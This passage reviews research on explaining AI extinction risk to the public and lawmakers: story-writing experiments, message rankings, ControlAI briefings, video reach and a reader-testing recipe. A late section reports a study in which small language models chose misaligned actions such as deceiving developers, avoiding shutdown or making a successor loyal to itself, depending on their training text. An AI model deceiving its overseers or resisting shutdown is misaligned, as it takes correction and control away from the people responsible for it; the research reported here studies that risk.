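In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers describe a system that helps people write a story about their own life in a future where a policy risk has come true. The risks concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity. People who wrote a story felt closer to the risk than people who read a short standard description, by 0.36 standard deviations for one topic and 0.38 for the other. An effect of 0.36 means the average story writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the description.

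The effect on policy views was less consistent. It was 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where the stories did not clearly do better than writing about something unrelated. Participants also helped write their own stories, which a speaker at a public meeting cannot arrange.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a similar gap between feelings and views. American parents read letters about climate change written as if from the future. They felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but the researchers detected no change in their support for climate policy or in how much they gave to related charities.

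Stories may be better at helping people think of harms than at changing what they want done. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Without a story, about 79% of the answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. Entropy, a measure of variety, was 2.3 without a story (equivalent to about 5 equally common types of harm), 2.9 with one (about 8) and 3.7 when people also discussed it (about 13). A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, and the research on support theory shows that naming more possibilities can make the whole danger seem more likely.

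There is also some evidence that explaining a mechanism can persuade people without a story. In 2016 the psychologists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported that few Americans could say how greenhouse gases warm the planet. After reading about 400 words on how it works, people understood it better and were more willing to accept that climate change is happening. But physicists agree on how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure it, whereas the later steps by which a superintelligent system could cause harm are conjecture, so an equally clear explanation of them might reasonably persuade fewer people.

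### Which warnings people choose

Campaigners have also asked what sort of warning makes people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

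This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them changed someone's mind. The message in last place might still persuade people who see it alone. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation, so people might answer differently now.

Putting a warning into story form doesn't automatically make it compelling. One mental health message, a one-sentence story about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme. The other two messages on that theme were about as likely to be people's favourite as their least favourite. This is only one example, though, and it may just be a bad sentence.

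Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigns start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to get rules, such as safety testing before release, that also cover catastrophic risks. This may be a sensible campaign strategy, but it doesn't help a speaker whose listener has just asked how AI could kill everyone, because a reply about jobs would sound like a change of subject.

### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

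Critics such as Heaven worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

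The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause these immediate harms than a catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many comparisons, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which is better evidence because it was the largest, didn't reproduce the result and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

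Even so, Hoes and Gilardi tested only part of the complaint. People can worry about two things at once more easily than a regulator with a small staff can work on both, and five headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals getting distracted, but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

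The claim about institutions needs evidence too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes, step by step, the version in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. In the paper's simpler explanation, ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also questions why more investment would make anyone neglect present harms, though it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could have that effect.

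A short explanation of extinction risk is unlikely to make listeners care less about deepfakes or discrimination, but research has not ruled out the broader worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

### Fear works better with something to do

In the 1960s the psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about the dangers of tetanus. Some booklets also included a campus map showing the health centre and a request to plan when to go. About 28% of the students who got these additions went for a vaccination, compared with 3% of those who got only the warning. A more frightening booklet changed what students said they thought, but it didn't get more of them to the health centre. Later reviews of research on such warnings, called fear appeals, have also found that the warnings tend to work better when they include an effective action people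 can take.

Those studies are mostly about health, where people can act to protect themselves, as they can't against superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that reminders of death make people defensive and so more likely to dismiss the message, but they admit that they are applying research from other fields and have no direct evidence about AI. People may also have ranked the extinction messages last because they thought extinction was unlikely.

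Still, a British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing on superintelligence halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The adviser giving the briefing, Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI, now mentions possible next steps much earlier in the conversation. A legislator might question a minister or support a bill, and other listeners can write to their representative. The speaker should admit that one letter won't do much, because a listener who feels misled about the remedy may also doubt the warning.

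### What practitioners report

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and it has briefed more politicians on the subject than most groups. Its evidence consists of campaigners' accounts of their own work, without a control group, but it covers many real conversations with people who had little time and no technical background.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), García Martínez reports that the statement "AI poses an extinction risk" usually prompts the reply "How so?" García Martínez found it better to begin with the one-sentence warning signed in 2023 by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies. The next steps were to show the list of signatories and then explain why they are worried. About one in three of the lawmakers agreed to support a public statement that mentioned extinction, although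 parliamentary staff had predicted that none would.

This seems to contradict the message test, in which extinction came last. But the lawmakers had up to 45 minutes with someone who could answer their questions, whereas the people in the test saw a single sentence. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more open to the subject than the average person.

Starting with famous names gets attention, but a listener may then accept the conclusion out of respect for the people who signed. García Martínez recognises this problem and points out that a politician who supports the campaign will have to explain why in their own words. To help with this, ControlAI uses short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". This one is easy to remember and helps explain how a system could acquire a goal nobody gave it. It doesn't explain how the system would then harm anyone, so the listener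 needs another phrase for that.

The briefings also revealed beliefs that listeners hadn't mentioned at first. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, and others thought that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. A staff member dismissed ChatGPT as "only good for chicken recipes". More detail about drones or viruses would not have addressed any of these doubts. García Martínez advises asking questions, such as whether boards always prevent harm, until the listener states the belief.

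García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that support grew faster once the campaign had 40 or 50 backers. Supporters introduced their colleagues, and constituents wrote to their representatives. By February 2026 there were over 100 supporters. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and at least 110 supporters, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters in July. Dividing supporters by parliamentarians briefed would not measure how well the explanation works, because by then many politicians had another reason to sign, which was that people they trusted had already done so.

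### Reach, persuasion and understanding

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reported viewing figures in December for two films that explain the same danger. The 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing. The second film, about the chatbot that called itself Hitler, had 2.7 million views and about 419,000 hours.

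People therefore watched each film for an average of just over nine minutes per view, which is a long time for a difficult subject. But some people watch to the end while others leave after a few seconds, and anyone who leaves early may see the frightening part of a long film without the caveats. Viewing figures also don't measure what people believed before or afterwards.

Reaching people, persuading them and helping them understand are different things. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, but Forlini's friend still didn't know what the danger was or what to do about it. A lawmaker who signs a statement because Hinton did has been persuaded, perhaps reasonably, but may not be able to describe any of the five steps from software to physical harm. Someone who can describe all five may still think the last one is impossible. The Harvard survey measured persuasion, and Hou and colleagues'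 reading test came closest to measuring understanding. A writer who wants to know whether an explanation is clear needs to test readers' understanding directly.

### An unintended audience

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, including stories about AI turning against people. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model learns from such texts that AIs misbehave.

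In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They based one situation on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

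| What the model trained on | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the main questions, but not like those in the textbook questions. Documents about bad behaviour made the model slightly worse on the main questions and no worse on the textbook questions. Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

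Tice and colleagues then trained their models further to be helpful and safe, as companies do. When they also instructed the models to behave well, the one trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen more good behaviour. Even the model with extra examples of bad behaviour ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that seeing a behaviour early may make it easier to train away later, though they also found that some ways of adding these examples did lasting damage.

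These models were far smaller than those people use, and choosing between two written answers isn't the same as acting. Removing text about AI also removed neutral and favourable text, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 45% and 31% to stories of disaster. The researchers generated an average of about 2,780 documents about bad behaviour for each main question, so one more published scenario would make almost no difference by itself.

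The results are therefore a poor reason to stop warning people and a better one for developers to add examples of good behaviour to their training text, which seems to work better than removing the bad ones. Writers can help a little by including an AI that behaves well, such as one that reports another system's plot. This would often improve the story too, since readers will otherwise wonder why every system takes the same side. But writers should treat detailed advice on how an AI could evade its monitors like any other information hazard.

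### A small test for a writer

No test seems to have compared a story with an argument, but anyone with a draft and a few hundred dollars can run one. A writer could compare the 150-word story about automated industry with a version that sets out the same five links as plain claims with reasons.

1. Make the two versions equally long, with the same facts and the same named author. If only one contains the mechanism, the result will be obvious and useless.
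2. Have a survey tool choose at random which version each reader gets. Don't let readers choose, and don't give one version to friends and the other to strangers.
3. Take the text away and ask, "In your own words, how could this lead to most people dying? Describe the steps."
4. Mix up the answers and have two people score them without knowing who read what, giving one point for each link that the reader connects correctly to the next step or to the final harm.
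5. Ask separately which parts were only illustrations, what would make the story less likely, and how likely the reader thinks the harm is.

The number of readers depends on how small a difference the writer wants to be able to detect. A common rule of thumb is

readers per version = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the average scores, in standard deviations. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

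| Difference to detect | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 0.8, obvious to anyone who reads the answers | 25 |
| 0.5, a moderate difference | 64 |
| 0.36, like the effect of writing a personal story on how close a risk felt | 123 |
| 0.2, a small difference | 400 |

Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, a five-minute test with 123 readers per version would cost about $340, plus the website's fees. Asking the same readers again a week later would cost more but would show what they remember.

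Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed the reading test because they wanted to know how a text affects those who take it in. A writer testing whether a text is clear should keep everyone, since the answers from people who misunderstood it are the most useful. If several readers write that the AI killed people out of hatred, the text needs a sentence about resources, even if the average score is good.
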